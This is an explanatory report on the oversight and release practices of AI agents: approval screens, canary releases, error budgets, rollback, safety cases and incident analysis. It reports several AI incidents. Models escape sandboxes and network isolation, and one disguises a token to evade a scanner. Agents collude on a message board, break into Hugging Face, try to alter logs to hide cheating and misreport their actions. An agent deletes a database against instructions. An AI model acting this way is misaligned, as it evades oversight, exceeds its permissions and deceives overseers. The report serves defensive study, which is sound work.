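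Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use, and the review rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a small number of very active people caused it. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

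### Designing an approval request

One response is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible applied to a coding agent, asking only about those calls would produce eight prompts per thousand.

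The booking agent is a harder case because every refund may be irreversible. The travel company could instead ask a supervisor to approve only unusual refunds, such as large ones, a second refund on the same booking or a payment to a new card. She would then never see a bad refund that looked ordinary. If 60% of bad refunds reached her and she caught 80% of those, she would catch only 48% of all bad refunds.

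Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Turning repeated approvals into permanent rules to reduce the number of prompts is therefore risky. They also recommend separate ways to reject a single action and an entire approach. Otherwise, if a user rejects the deletion of a database, the agent may look for another way to remove the data.

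An approval request should show exactly what the action will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* observes, approving it permits whatever code the script contains. For a payment, the supervisor should see the amount, the recipient, the reason and whether the company can get the money back. The harness should take these details from its own records, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

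*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking an agent's work should take less effort than accepting it uncritically. It cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants engaged more when checking was easier or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also notes that nearly all such evidence predates agents that work on long tasks.

An approval should apply to one specific call. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. To prevent this, the harness can store a digital fingerprint of the tool, its arguments and any files it will run, and accept each approval only once. If the supervisor approves a $640 refund and the agent changes it to $680, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the harness requires a new approval.

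Sometimes the agent needs to hand over the whole task. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends deciding in advance when an agent must stop and what it must pass on. In the paper's example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges stops if chart data are still missing after two hours, and it gives a clinician the relevant context and any unresolved conflicts. The authors haven't tested the method in a real deployment. For a refund that timed out, the supervisor would need to know that the agent has cancelled the seat, that nobody knows whether the payment went through, and what the customer has been told. If the agent told her only "refund failed", she might issue the refund a second time.

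### Trials of approval and review screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request raises the catch rate. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Violations refused | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
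|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen for the report.csv request showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules.

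Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it added a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. The last two screens did equally badly on violations that depended on several linked steps, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 on each. Better screens also took longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, approving a thousand refunds would take about nine hours, twice as long as with the simplest screen.

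Reviewers would probably catch fewer violations in ordinary work. The volunteers had good reason to stay alert because every second request contained a violation, unlike a supervisor who sees one bad refund in several hundred. The sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, so they can't show how well people review after months of approvals.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people decide better when they receive fewer prompts. In the trial, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

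Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. When a model selected which actions to ask about, participants received 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts and blocked only 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

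Fewer prompts didn't raise the catch rate in Yan's trial, but the trial took only about 11 minutes, so it couldn't test whether fewer prompts help people who would otherwise tire. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which weakens comparisons with that group. Some of the seven actions were arguably helpful. When participants had to review every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. They blocked the other six about 68% of the time.

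Reviewing a finished run is difficult too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the basket contained only two. The team then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with this screen, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

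### Safeguard or formality?

Supporters of human approval argue that consequential actions need a person because a person may have information the software lacks. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in its automatic filter came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. The company says the filter is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A person can also ask questions, delay a decision and answer for it afterwards. In the hospital example, Arora and colleagues never let the agent sign discharge orders.

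Critics reply that careful review is often missing in practice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that standard summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". Arora and colleagues cite earlier findings that oversight often exists in a system's design but not in its use, and that accountability erodes as autonomy increases.

A weak approval step can also move blame onto the operator. Suppose the supervisor has to approve 400 refunds a day while answering calls, and she approves a $4,000 payment to the wrong customer. Her name is beside the decision in the log, so the company can call it human error, even though the company set her workload, chose what the screen showed, and didn't give her a fair chance to catch the mistake.

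A company can test whether the critics are right about a particular approval step. The travel company could mix known bad refunds into the supervisor's normal queue at a realistic rate and count how many she refuses. The harness would have to block those refunds even if she approved them. If she missed most of them, the company could give her fewer cases and more time, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard and prevent the agent from making such payments at all.

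## Staged release, error budgets and rollback

Tests and reviewers don't catch every fault before release, so engineers also limit the damage a faulty version can do before somebody notices. They give each new version real work in stages and keep the old version ready to take over.

A version is the whole combination of model, prompt, tools, policy rules and harness code. If the travel company's engineers add a sentence to the booking agent's prompt, rename a field in the lookup tool or switch to a newer model, they have a new version, and the old test results may not apply. The company should ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model where one is available and treat any forced upgrade as a new release.

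### From offline tests to wider release

Suppose the engineers rewrite the prompt so that the agent can refund one passenger on a group booking. The new version could go through four stages.

| Stage | What the new version can do | Evidence that opens the next gate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Handle simulated bookings | It passes the injected faults and all past incidents, and does at least as well as the current version |
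| Shadow mode | Read real requests, while the harness records its refunds without paying them | Staff find no serious errors and judge its decisions at least as good as the current version's |
| Canary release | Pay refunds for 5% of customers | No severe failures, and no sign of a higher failure rate |
| Wider release | Pay refunds for 25% of customers, then 50%, then all | Errors, complaints and costs stay within set limits at each step |

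As with fault injection, the engineers should set these criteria before they see any results. If the new version fails at any stage, they go back to the old one, add the failure to the offline tests and start again.

Shadow mode tests a new version of the agent on real requests, which can include cases that nobody thought to add to the offline tests. The harness sends each request to both the current and new versions, but only the current version's refund reaches the payment service. If the versions disagree on 4% of 5,000 requests, staff can concentrate on those 200 cases. They should also check a sample of the rest, since both versions may make the same mistake.

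Shadow mode works less well on longer tasks. The new version might ask which passenger has cancelled, but the customer never sees the question because she is talking to the current version. The harness also has to invent a result for every action it holds back. If it always returns "refund accepted", the new version is never tested on a declined payment.

### What a canary release can detect

In a canary release, the team gives the new version a small share of real work and compares it with the old version before expanding. The travel company should choose the 5% of customers at random, because a version that received only simple bookings would look better than it is.

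The number of tasks a canary needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If the old version fails at rate *p*₁ and the new one at rate *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if there is one. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. The table assumes a thousand refunds a day, of which 50 go to the canary.

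| Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate | Tasks in each group | Time for a 5% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 2 days |
| 1% | 5% | 280 | 6 days |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 46 days |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 13 years |

A canary quickly exposes a badly broken version but takes a long time to reveal a slightly worse one. Comparing the canary with all the refunds on the old version shortens the wait, but telling a 2% error rate from a 1% rate would still take at least three weeks, so a company that changes its prompt every week would never finish the comparison. Splitting the refunds evenly would give an answer in five days, but it would expose half the customers to the new version. Shadow mode can need fewer cases because both versions handle the same requests. If the new version makes all of the old one's errors plus an equal number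 of new ones, about 800 requests are enough.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the new version is as good as the old one. If the test has 80% power, one in five versions that fail twice as often would still pass. A team that repeats the test every day and acts on the first significant result will reject good versions more than 5% of the time.

Rare, severe failures will usually not appear during a canary. If the new version exposes another customer's record once in 10,000 tasks, a canary of 2,300 tasks has only about a 20% chance of including one such case. The company has to prevent these failures by other means, such as a lookup tool that returns only the customer's own bookings. If one appears during the canary, the company should stop the release without waiting for statistical significance.

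### Error budgets

Once a version is in full use, the company needs to decide how many mistakes it will tolerate and what it will do if there are more. Site reliability engineers use service level objectives (SLOs) and error budgets for this. If a web service has an SLO of 99.9% and receives a million requests in a quarter, its error budget is 1,000 failed requests. Developers can release new features until they have used up the budget, after which they hold back releases and work on reliability.

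Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that a service shouldn't aim for 100% reliability. Beyond a certain point, extra reliability slows down new features and raises costs, and users hardly notice it because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. According to the same chapter, engineers at Google usually set quarterly availability targets and track them weekly or even daily. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends that engineers choose between repairs, such as automating rollbacks or moving to a replicated data store, by estimating how much of the error budget each would save.

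*The CASE Framework*, published in August 2026, applies the same idea to agents' decisions:

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*

Here *N* is the number of decisions and *B* is the number that may be bad. Bad decisions include ordinary failures, policy breaches, cost overruns, actions based on invented facts and actions outside the agent's authority. Under the framework, the company expands the agent's autonomy while plenty of the budget is left, sends more decisions to people as the budget runs down, and stops all expansion when it runs out.

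With an SLO of 99.5% over 20,000 decisions, the booking agent has a budget of 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 bad decisions, which has to last 20 days. A new version that gets 1% of refunds wrong would use it up in ten days if it handled every refund. In a 5% canary, the same version would make about ten errors over the 20 days, or a tenth of the budget.

Chance makes the rule hard to apply. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% will exceed its error budget about half the time, while one with a true rate of 0.4% will do so only about 1% of the time. The company therefore needs an agent with a true error rate somewhat below its target.

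The company also has to find the errors before it can count them, and most wrong refunds are silent failures. If it audits 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions and finds five errors, its best estimate is that the agent has made 100 errors in total. The 95% interval runs from about 30 to 230, so the company can't tell whether the agent is well within its budget or far over it.

When a new period begins, the remaining budget returns to 100, so the rule would give the agent its autonomy back even if nobody had fixed the fault that used up the last budget. Counting errors over the most recent 20,000 decisions avoids a sudden reset, but old errors still drop out of the count eventually, so the company should also require a repair before it expands autonomy again.

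*The CASE Framework* includes three studies covering 62 reported agent failures, 22 software tools and 35 public deployments. None of the studies tests whether linking autonomy to an error budget reduces harm.

### Separate budgets for separate harms

Wrong greetings and wrong deletions should have separate error budgets. Under a shared budget of 100 errors per 20,000 decisions, an agent that wrongly deleted 50 customers' records would have used only half the budget, while one that got 150 greetings wrong would have exceeded it. *The CASE Framework* recommends a dashboard that shows budget use by type of violation, but its formula still adds all violations together.

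The travel company could instead set a budget for each level of severity:

| Severity | Example | Budget per 20,000 decisions | Response when the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong greeting | 400 | Fix it in the next release |
| Moderate | A refund that is $10 too low | 100 | Stop releasing new features |
| Serious | A refund to the wrong customer | 5 | Require staff approval for all refunds |
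| Critical | Deleted records or exposed personal data | None | Stop the agent after the first case |

Having no budget for critical errors means that a single one is enough to stop the agent, however good the rest of its record is. A clean record is weak evidence that such errors won't happen. By the 3/*n* rule, 20,000 decisions without a deletion show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 6,700. The company can't rely on counting deletions, so it needs a permission rule that prevents them.

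Google notes that risk tolerance is typically part of the product definition for a safety-critical system, while Google's own reliability engineers have to work it out with the product's owners. The booking agent needs both approaches. The company can negotiate how many greetings may be wrong, but it should set the rule on exposed data before anyone builds the agent.

Budgets for some of these classes are easier to set in money. If a typical moderate error costs $10 to fix, a budget of 100 such errors costs $1,000, which the company can compare with the cost of extra staff. But errors also take other people's time and money. A customer who doesn't receive her refund may spend weeks arguing about it. It would therefore be hard to defend releasing a riskier version just because some of the budget was left.

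### What rollback can undo

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. *The CASE Framework* recommends that engineers roll back an agent's code, prompts and policies together. Otherwise, the old prompt might tell the agent to use a tool that exists only in the new code. The company should also confirm that the old model is still available, since a vendor may have withdrawn it.

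Restoring the old version prevents further mistakes of the same kind but doesn't reverse the ones the agent has already made. The new version may also have written false notes into the agent's memory, which the old version will read. The harness can hand customer conversations that are still in progress to staff, so that the old version doesn't have to continue the new version's plan.

To repair what has already happened, the company needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones.

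| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $240 to the wrong customer | Ask her to return it | The loss, if she refuses |
| Cancelled the wrong seat | Book another one | A higher fare, or no seats left |
| Deleted booking records | Restore them from a backup | The loss of any changes since the backup |
| Emailed one customer's details to another | Tell both customers and ask the recipient to delete the email | The recipient has already read it |

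Engineers should decide on a tool's compensating action when they build the tool. If they can't think of one, the agent probably needs permission before using that tool. A compensating action can time out like any other, so it also needs an idempotency key. The order of compensating actions also matters. If the agent cancelled a seat and paid a refund by mistake, staff should rebook the seat before they try to recover the refund, because the flight may fill up.

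A short delay can make some actions reversible. If the payment service sends refunds in hourly batches, the company can cancel any that are still waiting when it discovers a fault. Customers wait up to an hour longer, which is acceptable for a refund, but an agent that responds to server failures can't wait that long.

Nobody can undo the release of information, even by acting quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results in a public GitHub pull request. OpenAI soon closed the request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it.

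### How OpenAI stages and withdraws models

Model developers face the same decisions on a larger scale. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and many users found that it had become too flattering. The company began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI said in May that its offline tests had looked good and that users in a small live trial had liked the update, although some expert testers felt it behaved slightly oddly. The trial was a kind of canary, but it measured whether people liked the answers, which they often do when the answers are flattering.

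OpenAI designed a later internal model, the one that posted to GitHub, to work alone for very long periods. The company first gave a limited group of employees monitored access. The model was unusually persistent. When a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token (a kind of password), it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed such behaviour, so the company paused access.

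OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. To check the safeguards, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later, in July 2026.

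This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because OpenAI gives no counts and the replay used situations in which the company already knew the model had gone wrong, so it was a poor test for new kinds of failure. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" miss, the model ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that developers who keep patching the latest failure are sitting on "a time bomb". His concern is plausible, since a model might pass each new test without losing the tendency behind the failures. But while only a small group was using the model, the staged release did expose problems that the earlier tests had missed.

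OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets gates based on capability. The company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The stricter rule makes sense because an agent can do harm during training if it gets out of its sandbox.

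In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

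OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access later. The widely available version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers received the full capabilities.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes pushed ahead without permission or reached for outside tools that might be unsafe. Comparing it with the old version was essential because a new model can be more capable and still behave worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described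 the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. The release gates would face a harder test if OpenAI had to hold back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

By November, OpenAI had organised its process into three stages, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): sandboxed research, practical work by employees and release to outside users. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

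OpenAI can also stop work that has already passed a gate. On 20 September, a model in training found a way around the network restrictions and reached the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

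### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to explain why the tests a system has passed are enough, which a list of those tests doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They are already common in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes.

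A safety case for the booking agent might include the claim that bad refunds will cost no more than $75,000 a month. The argument would be that the agent decides 30,000 refunds a month, gets at most 0.5% of them (150) wrong, and can't pay more than $500 at a time, so the largest possible loss is 150 × $500 = $75,000. Audits would support the error rate, and tests of the payment service would support the limit. A reviewer could then challenge each step, for example by pointing out that the audits covered only single travellers, or that a fault could raise the error rate for several days before an audit found it.

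OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, Altman said that OpenAI now writes safety cases before frontier runs that it expects to increase capability significantly.

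The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that can block a run. They should also attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them.

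Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace everywhere a misaligned model's output was used. If the model generated training data or graded another model's answers, its faults may have spread, and deleting the model won't remove them.

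Mowshowitz thinks fully adopting the guidelines would be far better than current practice, but doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a prevented attempt to break the rules as an incident. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence of the model's tendencies as a successful one. The approval process also has a weakness, since all the proposed reviewers work for the company that wants to continue training. Altman has said he is open to independent auditors.

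On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building a more powerful system. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure what an agent can do with its tools, so the comparison would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations. OpenAI wants common limits partly because its September pause set it back while its rivals kept going. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage, but they would also slow OpenAI's competitors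 when it is already near the front.

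## Monitoring, incidents and corrective action

Rolling back a faulty version stops the damage but leaves the cause in place, so the next version may fail in the same way. Reliability engineers deal with causes through a loop called FRACAS, short for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Pan and colleagues recommend it for AI agents.

### The FRACAS loop

Suppose auditors find that the travel company's booking agent paid 12 refunds twice in one month. The engineers would work through six steps:

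1. Record each duplicate payment together with the log of the run that produced it.
2. Classify the failures by type and severity, here as duplicate payments of moderate severity.
3. Find the cause. In all 12 runs, the payment service's confirmation got lost, and the harness created a new idempotency key for the second attempt.
4. Fix it, by making the harness reuse the first key.
5. Verify the fix by replaying the 12 cases and injecting more lost confirmations.
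6. Compare the rate of duplicate payments before and after the change.

Replaying the cases shows only that the fix handles known failures, while comparing rates shows whether duplicates have become rarer in real use. Reliability growth is a sustained fall in the failure rate as engineers find and remove causes. Repairing a pump usually means replacing a part, but for an agent, Pan and colleagues also count retraining, a revised policy or a narrower permission as a repair, so the record needs a date and version number for each one.

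Suppose the agent made 12 duplicate payments in 20,000 refunds before the fix and 5 in 20,000 after it. The rate fell by more than half, but this is only weak evidence that the fix worked. If the fix did nothing, each of the 17 duplicates was equally likely to fall before or after it, and a split at least this favourable would occur about 7% of the time. With twice as many refunds in each period, the same rates would give 24 duplicates before and 10 after, and a split at least that favourable would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

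The comparison can also mislead in two ways that more data won't fix. Companies tend to make repairs after an unusually bad month, and the following month would probably have been better without them. And if the engineers improve their monitoring at the same time, they will find more of the failures, so the recorded rate can rise while the true rate falls.

The loop starts only when somebody notices a failure. Pan and colleagues recommend supplementing the fixed rules of a policy gate with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look ordinary while the sequence doesn't fit the task. For example, a booking agent might open 40 customers' records during one conversation. The response should grow with the risk, from extra logging to pausing the run, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. They would judge a monitor by the serious actions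 it misses, its false alarms, the time it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they have any outside effect.

### What an agent's log must hold

Engineers can't find a cause or compare rates unless the log links each failure to the conditions in which it occurred. The table adapts Pan and colleagues' list to the booking agent.

| What to record | Example | What engineers need it for |
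|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and rules | Comparing rates before and after a change |
| Exposure | The number of refunds and tool calls, including those that went well | Turning a count of failures into a rate |
| Information used | The booking records and memory notes the agent read | Checking whether the agent acted on bad data |
| Actions and permissions | Each tool call with its exact arguments, and the policy gate's decision | Finding the check that should have stopped the error |
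| People and other agents | Approvals, overrides and handoffs | Finding who could have caught the error, and what they saw |
| Effects and recovery | The sum paid and the sum recovered | Judging severity |
| Corrective action | The fix, its date and the version that includes it | Noticing when the same failure returns |

Exposure is easy to leave out because most of it is runs in which nothing went wrong. The unit used to measure it also matters. If the agent moves from single refunds to rebooking whole groups, its failures per task may rise while its failures per tool call stay the same. Recording both rates lets engineers see whether the agent got worse or the tasks got longer.

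The company can mask passport numbers and other sensitive details as long as engineers can still reconstruct what happened. It should also store the log where the agent can't edit it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read.

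### Why a count is not a rate

Pan and colleagues use data on driverless cars to show what such records make possible. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads report each disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, along with the miles driven. Four companies reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope (β) | Adjusted standard error | Estimated change in the rate per month |
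|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile, and Zoox's rate was about seven times as high. Waymo had the most disengagements in total and Pony AI the fewest, but the totals don't account for distance. Based on the rates, Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's only about 100,000.

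To see whether each company improved, Pan and colleagues fit a model in which the expected number of disengagements in month *t* is

miles driven × exp(α + β*t*)

The rate is multiplied by e^β each month. For Waymo, e^−0.021 is 0.979, so the rate fell by about 2% a month, or 38% from the first month to the last.

The simplest version of the model assumes that disengagements occur independently, so the variance of the monthly count equals its mean. Under that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's slope is 0.011, and the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, near the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was 2.03 times what independence implies. Standard errors grow with the square root of the variance, so the corrected standard error is 0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and the 95% interval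 runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's data justify more monitoring but not a claim of progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

This extra variation can arise when disengagements cluster, for example when a change of routes or vehicles affects many drives in the same month. The correction widens the estimated error but does not explain the clustering. Waymo's 224 disengagements provide about as much information on the trend as 110 independent ones would.

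Agent failures probably come in clusters. One bad prompt can cause 50 wrong refunds in an afternoon, and because they share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. A company that counts them separately will overestimate how precisely it knows its failure rate. It may also credit its next fix for a drop in failures that happened only because the cluster ended.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger because they miss hazardous driving in which nobody takes over. For the booking agent, the closest equivalent is a supervisor overriding a refund. A drop in overrides could mean that the agent has improved or that the supervisor has stopped reading the requests.

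### Which check failed?

No public record of agent failures comes close to the Californian one, which pairs every event with mileage. There are only accounts of individual incidents, which aren't enough to calculate a failure rate but can show which checks were absent, misconfigured or bypassed.

| Incident | Absent | Misconfigured | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a production database (July 2025) | A barrier between development and live data | | A written instruction to change nothing |
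| An outage at Amazon linked to its Kiro agent (December 2025) | Peer review of access to production | Access permissions | |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and the safeguards used in products | | Network isolation |
| Anthropic's models reach real organisations during tests (disclosed July 2026) | Live monitoring, and a check of network connections before the tests | Internet access | |

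Replit's coding agent deleted the database during a code freeze, after the user had told it not to change code or data. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Separating them is a better fix than a more forceful instruction, which the agent could also ignore.

Amazon disputes that its outage was an AI failure. It blames misconfigured access controls and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It says it has since added safeguards, including peer review for access to production. The misconfigured access controls were a real fault, but the agent may also have chosen a bad action. A good FRACAS record would treat both as possible causes, because narrower permissions limit the damage from a bad choice but don't make the next one less likely.

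### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in products. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal service for installing software. They used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, then searched for the answers to their tasks. They also used the service as a message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately shared what they found. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories.

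OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier, as its technical report shows:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board and network route | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
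| 5 July | The service had crashed, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Took it offline, revoked credentials, closed the known routes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and, a day later, connected them to the Hugging Face breach |

Responders had treated the outage as a compromised service, and their repairs closed the routes the agents had used. But the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for a way out. Restarting the tests was in effect a trial of the repairs, and the agents were back on the internet a day later, on 8 July. A written rule to stop the run whenever an agent escapes, whatever the state of the service, would have helped more than another patch.

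OpenAI's later analysis of the cause usefully compared the tasks discussed on the message board with the test as a whole. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes been rewarded in training for getting round a task's limits, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

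METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. Three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, this effort gained them nothing, because its own scorer didn't perform the check they were trying to defeat. Such events are also hard to count, since a database could record this case as one incident or as 1,200, and neither number would give a rate.

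OpenAI's corrective actions cover most of the missing or failed checks. It is moving high-risk code into virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and defining who may halt a run and who may approve restarting it.

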